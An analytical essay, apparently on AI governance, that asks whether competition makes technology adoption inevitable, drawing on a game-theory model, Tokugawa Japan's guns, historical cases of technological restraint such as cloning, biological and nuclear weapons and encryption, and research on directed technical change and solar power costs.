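If B declines, A gains 3 by adopting and nothing by declining. If B adopts, A loses 2 by adopting and 5 by declining. Whatever B does, A does better by adopting. The same is true for B, so both adopt and end up 2 worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result doesn't depend on governments calculating well, because a state that always declined would keep losing land until it had none left.

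Verification can change the outcome. Suppose that each state promises to decline as long as the other does, and that inspectors may notice a secret programme early enough for the other state to catch up before it loses any land. A cheat who is caught ends up with −2, and one who isn't gains 3. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating brings on average

3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p

If p is above 0.6, this is less than 0, which is what a state gets by keeping the promise. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they miss just under 40 percent of it. But if the land at stake were worth 20, they would have to catch more than 90 percent. Even perfect inspection doesn't guarantee restraint, because a state that expects its neighbour to adopt anyway should still adopt.

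If the advantage is small, no treaty is needed. A state would have to spend 2 to take land worth only 1, so both states would decline. A slow advantage has much the same effect. Land worth 5 that changes hands in 20 years is worth about 1.9 today to a government that discounts the future by 5 percent a year, which is less than the weapon costs. But a state that declined would still lose the land if its neighbour adopted the weapon, so a society can lose out to a competitor even when its leaders saw no good reason to act.

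Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers affect armies broadly but late, mostly by making the rest of the economy more productive. A country that neglected electricity would probably not lose its next war for lack of electrical weapons, but some decades later its factories would be unable to make what its rival's factories could.

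The result changes again if A is so strong that it can already take or keep whatever it wants. The new weapon would bring A no land, so A has no reason to pay for it, and A can threaten to invade if B tries to get it. A dominant state can thus hold back a technology that two equal states would both adopt. It could also impose one, so the outcome depends much more on what one government wants.

### What the mechanism needs

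Some evidence suggests that concentrated power slows adoption. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad examined two hundred years of data and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when several states shared power than when a few held most of it. Governments also tended to promote adoption when they worried about foreign rivals. Both findings fit Dafoe's mechanism. However, the world has only one distribution of power at a time, and it has changed significantly only a few times in two centuries, so it is hard to rule out that other changes in the same years explain the results.

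Rivalry also has to be strong. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. Britain, for example, has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so it can choose its housing policy without fear of invasion. Companies, including AI developers, face rivals every day, but a company's failure seldom threatens its country's survival. Dafoe replies that appeals to national security still move governments. That is true, but it shows only that leaders feel pressure, and they may overestimate it.

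Rivals must also be able to tell what works, which is hard. In the war of 1870, French infantry had a rifle with about twice the range of the Prussian one, but France lost, largely because Prussia had better artillery and mobilised faster. Other armies copied Prussia's general staff, and some, including the British and American armies, also adopted its spiked helmets. Enough wars might show which of these practices helped, but states fight few wars that could settle the question, and technology may have changed before the next one.

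Competition also explains why societies adopt technologies better than it explains why people invent them. States at war do pay for research, as they did for radar, and this can speed up an invention, but they can adopt only what somebody has thought of. Rome fought its neighbours for centuries without gunpowder, though it would have been extremely useful. Chinese alchemists invented it, probably while looking for medicines to prolong life. In the Seshat data on weapons, world population and contact between regions mattered more than the character of any one state, which also suggests that new ideas depend on much more than military need.

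### Guns or governments first?

European rulers adopted guns over several centuries, while their armies and governments were growing. The historian Geoffrey Parker argued that guns were the main cause of this growth. Muskets defeated cavalry, and cannon made old castles useless. Besieging the new fortresses built to resist cannon took huge armies, which only a well-organised state could supply. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can adopt this kind of determinism without noticing.

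Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, uses Japan to test Parker's explanation. By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought developed firearms to Japan in 1543. If guns led to large infantry armies and stronger governments, both should have appeared well after that date. Morillo finds that they were already developing before it. From 1477, provincial lords called daimyo had been building compact, well-run domains and fighting each other for survival.

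Morillo thinks government had to come before effective infantry. Horses usually refuse to charge into a solid block of men, so foot soldiers can hold off cavalry as long as nobody runs. Each man therefore has to trust his neighbours, and this usually takes drill. Only a ruler with money and authority can gather thousands of men and feed them while they practise. Swiss infantry won battles by holding formation with pikes, a weapon earlier armies could easily have made.

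Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, reports that Japanese forces were using simpler handguns by the 1520s, which makes 1543 a less precise starting date than Morillo's test requires. These earlier guns were probably too few to have transformed government, so Morillo's conclusion seems likely to hold. It counts against the idea that the gun created the modern state, but not against Dafoe's mechanism, since daimyo who organised badly tended to lose their domains. Rivalry favoured a form of government first and a weapon later. Dafoe's theory can accommodate this because it applies to organisations as well as machines, but that breadth also makes it harder to refute.

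### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan's later history at first seems to be a serious counterexample. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese gave up firearms after 1637 for more than two centuries. Before then, Japanese guns had arguably been ahead of European ones, according to the summary of his account in Kirkus Reviews (1979). Perrin concluded that people can control technology. In *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a reviewer for Dartmouth Alumni Magazine doubted that an oddity from a closed country at peace could prove so much.

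Japanese historians reject the story itself. In *Giving Up the Gun?*, Enomoto (2018) collects some of their figures. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors owned 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 there were 586 guns. Villagers used them to hunt and to keep boar and deer away from crops. Galindo García cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the period, and describes how warriors turned marksmanship into a martial art with its own schools and scrolls. Dafoe is therefore wrong to say in the interview that Japan "lost the technology".

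The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603, did restrict guns. They required gunsmiths at Nagahama to get permission for each order, and later paid them a stipend whether or not they made anything. Output in the city of Sakai rose from 290 guns a year in the 1620s to about 2,500 in the 1660s, helped by demand from farmers, and then fell steeply. Flintlocks, which don't need a burning cord to fire, had reached Japan by 1643, but Japanese armies never adopted them.

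Historians disagree about how deliberate this was. Alexander Astroth, quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy (2021) in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, argues that the shoguns deliberately ended gun-making and innovation, and that peace alone would not have ended them. The two explanations are compatible, since peace removed most of the demand for better weapons, and the shoguns, having just defeated their rivals, had good reason to keep that demand low.

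Tokugawa Japan thus resembles the case in the two-state example where one state is dominant. Inside the country, one ruler could prevent the daimyo from competing in arms. The sea made invasion difficult, so foreign states put little pressure on Japan until their ships and guns were overwhelmingly better, as they were by 1853. That July the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to demand that Japan open its ports, and promised to return with more. The shogunate was too weak to rearm the country alone and had to let the domains rearm themselves. Two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the revolt that overthrew it in 1868, and the new government began importing Western industry and weapons.

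The history supports Dafoe's mechanism fairly well. Japan's weapons stopped improving when rivalry ended, and the country modernised quickly when rivalry returned. But Dafoe looked for an unusually clear case and says that most are messier, so Japan is evidence that the mechanism operates, but not of how often. It also operated very slowly. The last major battle between Japanese lords was in 1615, and Perry arrived 238 years later, so nine or ten generations lived under an arrangement that competition eventually overturned.

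## Which technologies have been held back, and for how long?

The Tokugawa shoguns could hold back better guns because they had no armed rivals at home and the sea kept foreign ones away. Modern governments have had neither advantage, and their record is mixed. The cases also differ in whether people restrained a technology's research, building, spread or use.

| Technology | What people restrained | Who restrained it | How long | Main cost | Close substitute |
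|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Use in people | Governments and scientists | About 30 years so far | Some people lose their only route to a genetically related child | Fertility treatment, for most people |
| Biological weapons | Building and use | States, by treaty | Since 1975, with a huge secret breach | Little military loss | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Nuclear weapons | Spread and use | States, by treaty, alliance and force | Use since 1945, spread since about 1970 | Inspections, security guarantees, air strikes | An ally's weapons, for some states |
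| Nuclear power | Building | Governments and voters | Decades, in some countries | Dearer or dirtier electricity | Coal, gas, hydroelectricity |
| Textile machinery | Spread abroad | British Parliament | 1690s to 1843 | Lost exports | Hand methods, far slower |
| Printing in England | Number of presses, and content | Crown and Parliament | 1662 to 1695, with a gap | Fewer books and newspapers | Copying by hand |
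| Strong encryption | Export | US government | Until 2000 | Weaker security abroad | None |

### Cloned horses but no cloned people

In 1996 scientists near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep from an adult sheep's cell, the only success in 277 attempts. Dozens of countries have since banned human reproductive cloning, which means making a baby with the same genes as an existing person. The United States has no federal ban, though several states ban it. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect said it had produced a cloned baby, but it never provided any evidence, and nobody has made a credible claim.

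Research on cloning continued. In 2013 a team in Oregon made cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai put 79 cloned embryos into 21 surrogate monkeys and got two live births. Breeders clone horses commercially, and in 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won a major final riding six clones of the same mare.

The restraint has therefore applied to one use of a technique that keeps improving. People have also given up little by it, because most who need help to have children can use ordinary fertility treatment, and early cloning would probably have meant many miscarriages and sick babies. A ban on something few people want is a weak test of whether a technology can be held back, and even that kind of ban can fail if one person is determined enough. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as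 embryos, although nearly all his colleagues thought this was far too early. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

### A treaty with no inspectors

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. He saw little use for them, since the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and germs might spread to the attacker's own troops. A cheap weapon of mass destruction was also more useful to poor countries than to rich ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975 with no inspectors.

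The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work went on at Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on smallpox, plague and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western officials learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

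The treaty did not stop the world's largest germ weapons programme, so it was not a clear success. Still, most countries able to make these weapons seem not to have done so, and as far as anyone knows, no government has used them on a large scale in war since 1945. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty, because generals had their own reasons to dislike a weapon that works slowly and can't be aimed.

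### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that by the 1970s there might be "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons. Four countries had them then, and nine do now. Kennedy was campaigning for a treaty to limit nuclear tests, so he had a motive to choose a frightening number, but many officials shared his fear. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil took steps toward a bomb and stopped, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

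According to Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), between 31 and 38 states have started or considered a nuclear weapons programme. Ten of them, including South Africa, built weapons, so roughly 70 percent stopped before building any. That figure somewhat overstates restraint, because a government that discussed a bomb for a few months counts as much as one that spent years on it.

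The first attempt to control nuclear weapons had failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage dangerous nuclear work everywhere. America would give up its own bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what scholars have learned from this, including Boudreaux's argument that a plan which locks in one country's lead cannot look fair to its rivals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also favoured countries that already had the bomb, yet nearly every state joined it. In return, the others received benefits including help with nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would stay without the bomb too.

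Governments have gone beyond treaties to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend Japan and West Germany, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programs. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. India, Pakistan and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. But if Kennedy's forecast was at all reasonable, the treaty and these other measures probably kept the number of nuclear states well below what it would otherwise have been.

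### Reactors that nobody built

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, describes three technologies that people held back despite strong reasons to use them. It draws on research by Jeffrey Heninger. One of the three is nuclear power, which Italy banned. The United States allowed it, but by AI Impacts' estimate safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build. Some countries have lost tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives by holding nuclear power back, mostly because of air pollution from burning coal.

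The tenfold figure probably overstates how much regulators are to blame. High interest rates and badly managed building sites also raised costs, and reactors became more expensive even in France, where the state strongly supported them.

AI Impacts is more convincing on how restraint reinforces itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a steady fraction. If that fraction was 20 percent, three doublings would have cut the cost to about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). When countries stopped ordering reactors, builders stopped learning, the price stayed high, and fewer customers wanted one. A limit on building can therefore slow a technology's development even if nobody restricts research.

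Opponents of nuclear power held it back in particular countries, which could burn coal and gas instead. It kept spreading elsewhere. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, and China has built dozens.

### Machines in pieces

From the 1690s Britain banned the export of certain machines, and it later banned skilled workers from taking their trades abroad. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the Board of Trade's records to show that these laws became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite officials' ingenuity. Parliament lifted the ban on workers in 1824 and the ban on machine exports in 1843.

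William Gladstone, then in charge of the Board of Trade, told the House of Commons in August 1843 why the ban on exporting machinery had failed. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that exporters took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. Customs officers had to sell any piece they seized, but nobody else wanted a single part of a machine, so the owner bought it back for almost nothing and exported it. The newest machines often weren't on the banned list. Hansard also records that customs officers were already finding it very difficult in 1825 to tell which machines were legal to export. Smuggling was so routine that shipments could be insured, at a cost that Charles Babbage, in a chapter reposted by HackerNoon, put at 30 to 40 percent.

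Gladstone said that foreign manufacturers had once paid 50 percent more than British ones for their machines. But opponents of repeal had themselves calculated that machinery made up at most 5 percent of the value of the finished goods. The higher price of machines therefore added at most about 2.5 percent to the cost of those goods, which cheaper labour or a modest tariff could easily offset.

The ban on emigration may even have helped foreign industry. According to Hansard, a committee reported in 1824 that many British artisans stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they would be punished at home. William Cockerill, an emigrant mechanic, had started building textile machines in what is now Belgium in 1799. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though Gladstone admitted that 1838 was an exceptional year.

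Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu conclude in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its industrial technology. The ban on exporting machinery clearly failed to keep the machines in Britain, but it is harder to show that it caused no delay. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, and Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in Derbyshire, did not get a copy working in Rhode Island until 1790. Some of those 21 years may be due to the law, and some to a lack of skilled workers, money and customers in America. Gladstone is also a biased source, because he wanted the ban repealed. He said both that it had no practical effect and that it had driven foreign buyers to Belgium, which is hard to reconcile.

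### Presses and keys

England tried to control printing through the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, which allowed most master printers to keep only two presses and required officials to approve books before publication. Printers often evaded these rules, but after Parliament let the Act lapse in 1695, daily and provincial papers appeared. According to History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century*, the number of newspapers printed each year in England rose from under one million in 1690 to 14 million in 1780. Growing trade and literacy must explain part of the rise, but the timing suggests that licensing had held newspapers back.

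Barnett and colleagues count the printing press as a failure of restraint because Catholic monarchies tried to control it and could not stop the growth of Protestantism. That holds for Europe as a whole, but Protestantism never gained much ground in Spain or Italy. Censorship did harm there, though. In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) studied authors whom the Church had put on its Index of Forbidden Books. In a summary for the CAGE Research Centre (2022), they write that censorship encouraged creative people to move to places that resisted it.

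The longest delay was to printing in the Ottoman Empire. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by about 1500, but the authorities first permitted a press for books in Ottoman Turkish in 1727, some 270 years after Gutenberg's Bible. Older histories attribute this to a ban by the sultans. The historian Kathryn Schwartz has argued that the evidence for such a ban is weak, and low demand and a large supply of skilled scribes may explain much of the delay. If she is right, this was slow adoption rather than restraint.

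The American attempt to control encryption was much shorter. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could generally export only versions with short keys, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days by using about 120 computers to try the possible values. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many, which is too many to search this way. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but given the authorities access to a spare key.

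The Clipper chip and the export limits on encryption both failed. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread around the world after its release in 1991, and his supporters later exported the code legally as a printed book, which people abroad scanned. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Zimmermann in 1996 without charging him, although Barnett and colleagues mention the prosecution of developers. They also say that the controls collapsed within five years, which is true of the Clipper chip, but the main export limits lasted until 2000.

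During those years many ordinary users outside the United States had browsers with deliberately weak encryption. In 2015, 15 years after the rule that had led to it ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak encryption. The controls delayed strong encryption for ordinary people but hardly affected anyone determined to get it.

### Maas's "paths untaken"

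Famous cases like these are a poor sample, because writers pick them to make a point. Maas has tried to collect a much larger set. He says his survey, which he calls "paths untaken", has about 160 candidate cases, but he describes it as a preliminary longlist in which many cases need far more analysis. In the notes to *Can we pause AI Development?*, a podcast interview, the survey is also described as incomplete.

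Maas looked for any case in which people delayed a technology, declined to build it or abandoned it after building it, whether they acted alone, by agreement or under outside pressure. These cases are therefore not a random sample of all technologies. He rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well its lessons would transfer to advanced AI, and he calls these ratings subjective.

Maas's essay gives varied examples. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, a proposed national computer network. For centuries English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The reasons for restraint include fear of accidents, treaty commitments, cost, public pressure and quarrels between departments.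 Maas thinks restraint has been easiest where a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked the idea. He finds these conditions weaker or absent in AI.

Some of the examples are weak evidence of restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. Maas says that electric cars declined in the 1900s because buyers found petrol cars more masculine, but batteries were heavy and petrol cars could travel much further. He includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, although Japanese villagers owned large numbers of guns throughout the period. He also credits treaties with ending Vietnam-era weather control programmes, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Vietnamese supply routes in 1972, five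 years before the 1977 treaty against it.

Many of the other cases concern a single country. If France gives up hovertrains, other countries can still build them, so the case is weak evidence about whether the world can do without a technology. Maas's survey is good evidence that governments and companies often abandon projects that once looked promising or even inevitable. It can't yet show how often they do so because of danger, or how often the whole world gives up a technology.

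### Testing the substitute claim

Barnett and colleagues accept that the world has stopped human cloning and that the United States nearly ended nuclear power. They attribute the decline of nuclear power to the availability of coal and gas at a similar price. They argue that cloning would take many decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. But if a technology offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage, they expect efforts to prevent it to fail, though people may manage to delay or regulate it.

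A counterexample to this claim would be a technology that several rivals knew how to build but all went without for generations, even though each expected a large and early gain from it and had no comparable alternative. None of the cases in the table meets all these conditions.

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, comes close in scale. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. It would work within months or years, much faster than cutting emissions. Yet no government has deployed it, and opponents have blocked even small experiments. The example is imperfect because a country that paid for the cooling would share it with its rivals. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who would gain to be the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show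 resistance to real temptation. Barnett and colleagues could therefore keep their claim by specifying that the advantage must go to whoever adopts the technology, which is probably what they meant.

Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues chose as the true test of their claim, are a harder case for them. The world did build the bomb, as they would predict. But most states that could have built one did not, and some of those had no close substitute. Sweden in the 1950s had uranium and good engineers, faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic, and belonged to no alliance. It gave up its programme during the 1960s. Barnett and colleagues might answer that Swedish leaders expected American help in a war, which is plausible, since Swedish officers had secretly prepared to cooperate with NATO. But if hoping for help without a written promise counts as a substitute, one can be found for nearly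 any country that held back. Their claim can be tested only if someone lists the acceptable substitutes before looking at which countries held back.

Having a substitute makes it easier to give up a weapon, but doesn't guarantee that a country will do so. Nixon considered nuclear weapons an adequate substitute for biological ones. Soviet leaders had thousands of nuclear warheads and built biological weapons anyway.

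How easily people can copy or hide a technology may matter at least as much. Bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, conspicuous plants to produce, so other governments have time to object. Reactors are even easier to see. But a germ weapons factory can look like a vaccine factory, machine parts fit in a crate, and software is free to copy. Ease of copying or hiding explains the history of nuclear power as well as the availability of substitutes does. It explains the weapons better, since the bomb spread slowly despite having no equal, and the Soviet Union cheated on the germ weapons ban despite having an alternative. Both factors probably play a part, though a handful of famous cases can't settle the matter. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves point out that few past technologies, if any, could have raised output tenfold, so there is very little history on which to base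 a rule about such technologies.

### Does slowing the spread count?

Barnett and colleagues treat the spread of nuclear weapons as a failure of control because several countries have them. By that standard, restraint succeeds only if nobody ever builds the technology. That is the right test of whether a technology can be prevented altogether, but a poor test of whether restraint is worthwhile.

Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2) that could fight a nuclear war with each other, and 25 would make 300. Most of those pairs would never come close to war, and the danger varies between them, but keeping the number of nuclear states low removes many chances for something to go wrong. Nuclear states have also refrained from using their weapons in war since August 1945, even in wars they lost.

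Partial restraint helps much less if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. AI Impacts makes this distinction when it compares AI with nuclear power. Halving the number of nuclear power stations roughly halves the waste they produce, whereas one sufficiently dangerous AI system might threaten everyone. An engineered germ that spread easily would be similar. For technologies like these, the Soviet programme matters more as a precedent than how many states kept their promise.

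Delay can also be valuable, depending on how people use the time. Thirty years without cloned babies have given scientists time to learn how often cloned animals are unhealthy. Britain's restrictions on exporting machinery gave its manufacturers little they could use and cost its machine makers a good deal. One member of Parliament, quoted in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, complained that machine makers could not fill orders worth £20,000 while unemployed workmen starved nearby.

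### Missing records and unfinished waits

Maas argues that his survey probably undercounts restraint. A new weapon leaves evidence such as factories, manuals and often victims, but a project stopped at the first meeting may leave only a memo in a closed archive. Historians who find the memo may conclude that the idea would never have worked, even if the people at the meeting believed it would. But researchers looking for restraint are likely to find it, and may credit caution for a decision that was about money. These errors bias the count in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

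Secrecy is another source of error in judging which technologies have been held back. In 1985 the Soviet biological weapons program, Biopreparat, was near its peak, yet a careful outside observer could have listed biological weapons as a success because the treaty banning them was ten years old and no large breach had been proven. Some of today's successes may look different once archives open or another scientist defects.

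For recent technologies, "never developed" can only mean "not developed yet". Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that someone will produce a cloned baby and the world will hear of it. At 2 percent, the probability of thirty years without a known cloned baby is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent; at 10 percent, it is about 4 percent. Thirty years without one is therefore decent evidence against a yearly chance of 10 percent or more, but is consistent with a chance of 2 percent, at which the average wait is fifty years. The true chance is unlikely to be fixed, since cloning gets easier as researchers practise on monkeys and horses.

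## Can invention be turned in a chosen direction?

Governments can change the course of a technology without banning it, by making it more profitable for inventors to work on something else. American manufacturers neglected the efficiency of air conditioners in the 1960s, when energy was cheap, but began to improve it after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Economists call this kind of response directed technical change. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, trace the idea to John Hicks, who suggested in 1932 that when something becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it.

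The best-known model, in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012), has a clean sector and a dirty one, such as solar and coal power. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses the sector where an invention would earn more. Improving a good machine by 10 percent is worth more than making the same improvement to a poor one. The more advanced sector also tends to be larger, so it has more customers for a new machine. But the backward sector's product is scarcer and more expensive, which raises the reward for inventing there. If customers can easily switch between the two products, the advantages of better machines and more customers outweigh the higher price, and scientists go to whichever sector is already ahead.

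In a simple case, where research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the comparison comes down to

profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = (1 + q) × A꜀ ÷ A_d

Here A꜀ and A_d are the quality of clean and dirty technology, and q is the rate at which the government subsidises the profits of clean inventors.

Suppose dirty technology starts at 2 and clean technology at 1, and research improves a technology by 10 percent per period. Without a subsidy, clean research earns half as much as dirty research, so every scientist works on dirty technology and the gap widens forever. A subsidy of slightly more than 100 percent moves them all to clean technology. After eight periods, clean technology has reached 2.14, while dirty technology is still at 2. The government can then end the subsidy, and the scientists will keep working on clean technology.

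Waiting makes the change more expensive. If the government starts five periods later, dirty technology has reached 3.22, and the subsidy must begin at more than 222 percent and last thirteen periods. Economic growth is also slow during the catch-up because scientists are improving the weaker technology.

A temporary subsidy works this well only if the products are close substitutes. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which customers shift from one product to the other when their relative price changes by 1 percent. In the model, dirty production stops growing after a temporary subsidy if the elasticity is above 1 divided by labour's share of production costs, or 1.5 if labour is two-thirds of costs. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite estimates of 2 to 3 for clean and dirty energy, and more than 3 in electricity. Below the threshold, scientists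 may switch permanently to clean research, but dirty production keeps growing, so the government has to keep intervening. If customers need both products together, as they need engines and tyres, research goes to whichever is lagging, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect.

The model assumes that clean inventions can be found, but subsidies can also attract inventors to a problem that has no solution, such as building a perpetual-motion machine. The model also omits the spread of knowledge between the two sectors, which can weaken the established technology's lead. Electric cars, for instance, benefited from years of work on batteries for laptops and phones.

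### Fuel taxes, carbon permits and patents

Car makers sell in several countries, whose fuel taxes differ widely. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used these differences to test the theory in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change* (2012), a working paper they published in revised form in 2016. They counted only inventions with patent applications in Europe, Japan and the United States, which excludes most trivial ones. From 1978 to 2005, they found about 6,500 clean patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and 18,500 dirty ones, for combustion engines.

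Each firm's fuel price was an average across countries, weighted by where the firm had patented its inventions before 1986, as a sign of where it expected to sell. For a firm with 20 American patents and 10 Japanese ones, the American price counted for two-thirds of the average and the Japanese price for one-third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. Between 1986 and 2005, a 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Because the comparison was between firms in the same year, a worldwide recession or a jump in the price of crude oil can't explain the difference.

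Firms also tended to keep innovating in the same direction. A firm with 10 percent more past clean patents filed about 3 percent more new clean ones, while a firm with 10 percent more past dirty patents filed nearly 6 percent more new dirty ones. In a simulation with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean car patents didn't overtake the dirty stock until well after 2030. With a permanent 40 percent rise in fuel prices in 2006, it did so in 2020. Firms' tendency to build on their past work, which had favoured the combustion engine, now reinforced the shift to clean technology. Aghion and colleagues found no significant effect of government research subsidies on clean patents, perhaps because most of that money went to making ordinary engines more efficient.

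The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, requires large plants to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. It covers steel plants that can make more than 2.5 tonnes an hour and glassworks that can melt more than 20 tonnes a day. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, compared similar firms on either side of such limits. The market increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent among the firms it covered, without reducing their other patents. For Europe as a whole, the increase was just under 1 percent. A later review by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous gives 30 percent for the firms in the matched comparison, so the estimate depends a good deal on which firms are counted.

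The 1 percent effect across Europe is small, but the policy was weak at first, and the price of a permit fell almost to zero in 2007. A stricter policy, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, had a much larger effect. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Eugenie Dugoua, whose study Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe, found that patents on substitutes for CFCs rose by 400 percent relative to patents on similar chemicals.

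These studies are good evidence that inventors respond to prices and rules. They are weaker evidence about what reaches customers, because many patents never become products.

### How solar panels became cheap

With solar power we can look at the price of the product itself. A learning curve relates a product's cost to the total amount ever made. Since the 1970s, the cost of solar modules (panels without their mountings and wiring) has fallen by about 20 percent each time total output has doubled, so

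cost after n doublings = starting cost × 0.8ⁿ

Ten doublings multiply total output by 1,024 and reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its starting level. The early doublings are the easiest to pay for because they require the fewest purchases. Starting from one megawatt of panels, the first doubling requires buying one more megawatt, and the tenth requires another 512.

A learning curve can't establish that making more panels lowers their cost, because cheaper panels also sell better. The graph could also look the same if research had steadily reduced the cost while sales happened to grow. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) therefore broke the cost of a module into its parts and estimated how much each change had saved. Between 1980 and 2012, the cost fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt, in 2015 dollars.

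| Change between 1980 and 2012 | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| Modules turned 15.2 percent of sunlight into electricity, up from 8 percent | 23% |
| Materials other than silicon became cheaper | 21% |
| Silicon fell from $126 to $26 per kilogram | 16% |
| Wafers became thinner, and less silicon went to waste | 14% |
| Wafers became larger | 11% |
| A typical factory grew from 1 to 1,000 megawatts a year | 11% |
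| Factories rejected 5 percent of their output instead of 25 percent | 7% |

Other changes in factory costs offset about 4 percent of the fall. No single breakthrough caused the fall, and the main cause changed over time. Larger factories contributed 8 percent of the fall before 2001 and 36 percent of the fall after 2001.

To estimate the effect of policy, Kavlak and colleagues sorted these savings by source. Their figures imply that research accounted for about 59 percent, economies of scale for 22 percent and practice on the factory floor for 7 percent. Much of the rest came from the computer chip industry, which had learned to make silicon cheaply for its own purposes. The researchers credited policies that expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, with all the savings from scale and practice and half the savings from research, assuming that companies had done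 about half of the research. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* attributes about 60 percent of the savings to these market policies and roughly 30 percent to government-funded research.

The 60 percent figure depends heavily on how much of the savings from research came from companies. If a quarter did, market policies would account for about 44 percent, and if three-quarters did, the share would be 73 percent. More seriously, the calculation counts all the effects of market growth as effects of policy, although satellites, pocket calculators and remote telephone stations would have needed solar cells anyway. Still, Gregory Nemet, a professor of public affairs who was not involved in the study, agreed that growing demand was the most important driver in the later years, and he attributed that growth to policies in Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China.

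### Did policy change the destination or only the date?

Someone who thinks technology follows a fixed course can accept all this and say that solar power would have become cheap anyway. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, long before climate policy existed, and the chip industry would have made silicon cheaper regardless.

Even so, the delay could have been long. Suppose policy made total output grow by 40 percent a year, and growth would have been 15 percent without it. Output would double about every two years with the policy and every five without it, so ten doublings would take 21 years instead of 50. Without the policy, the panels would become just as cheap, but 29 years later.

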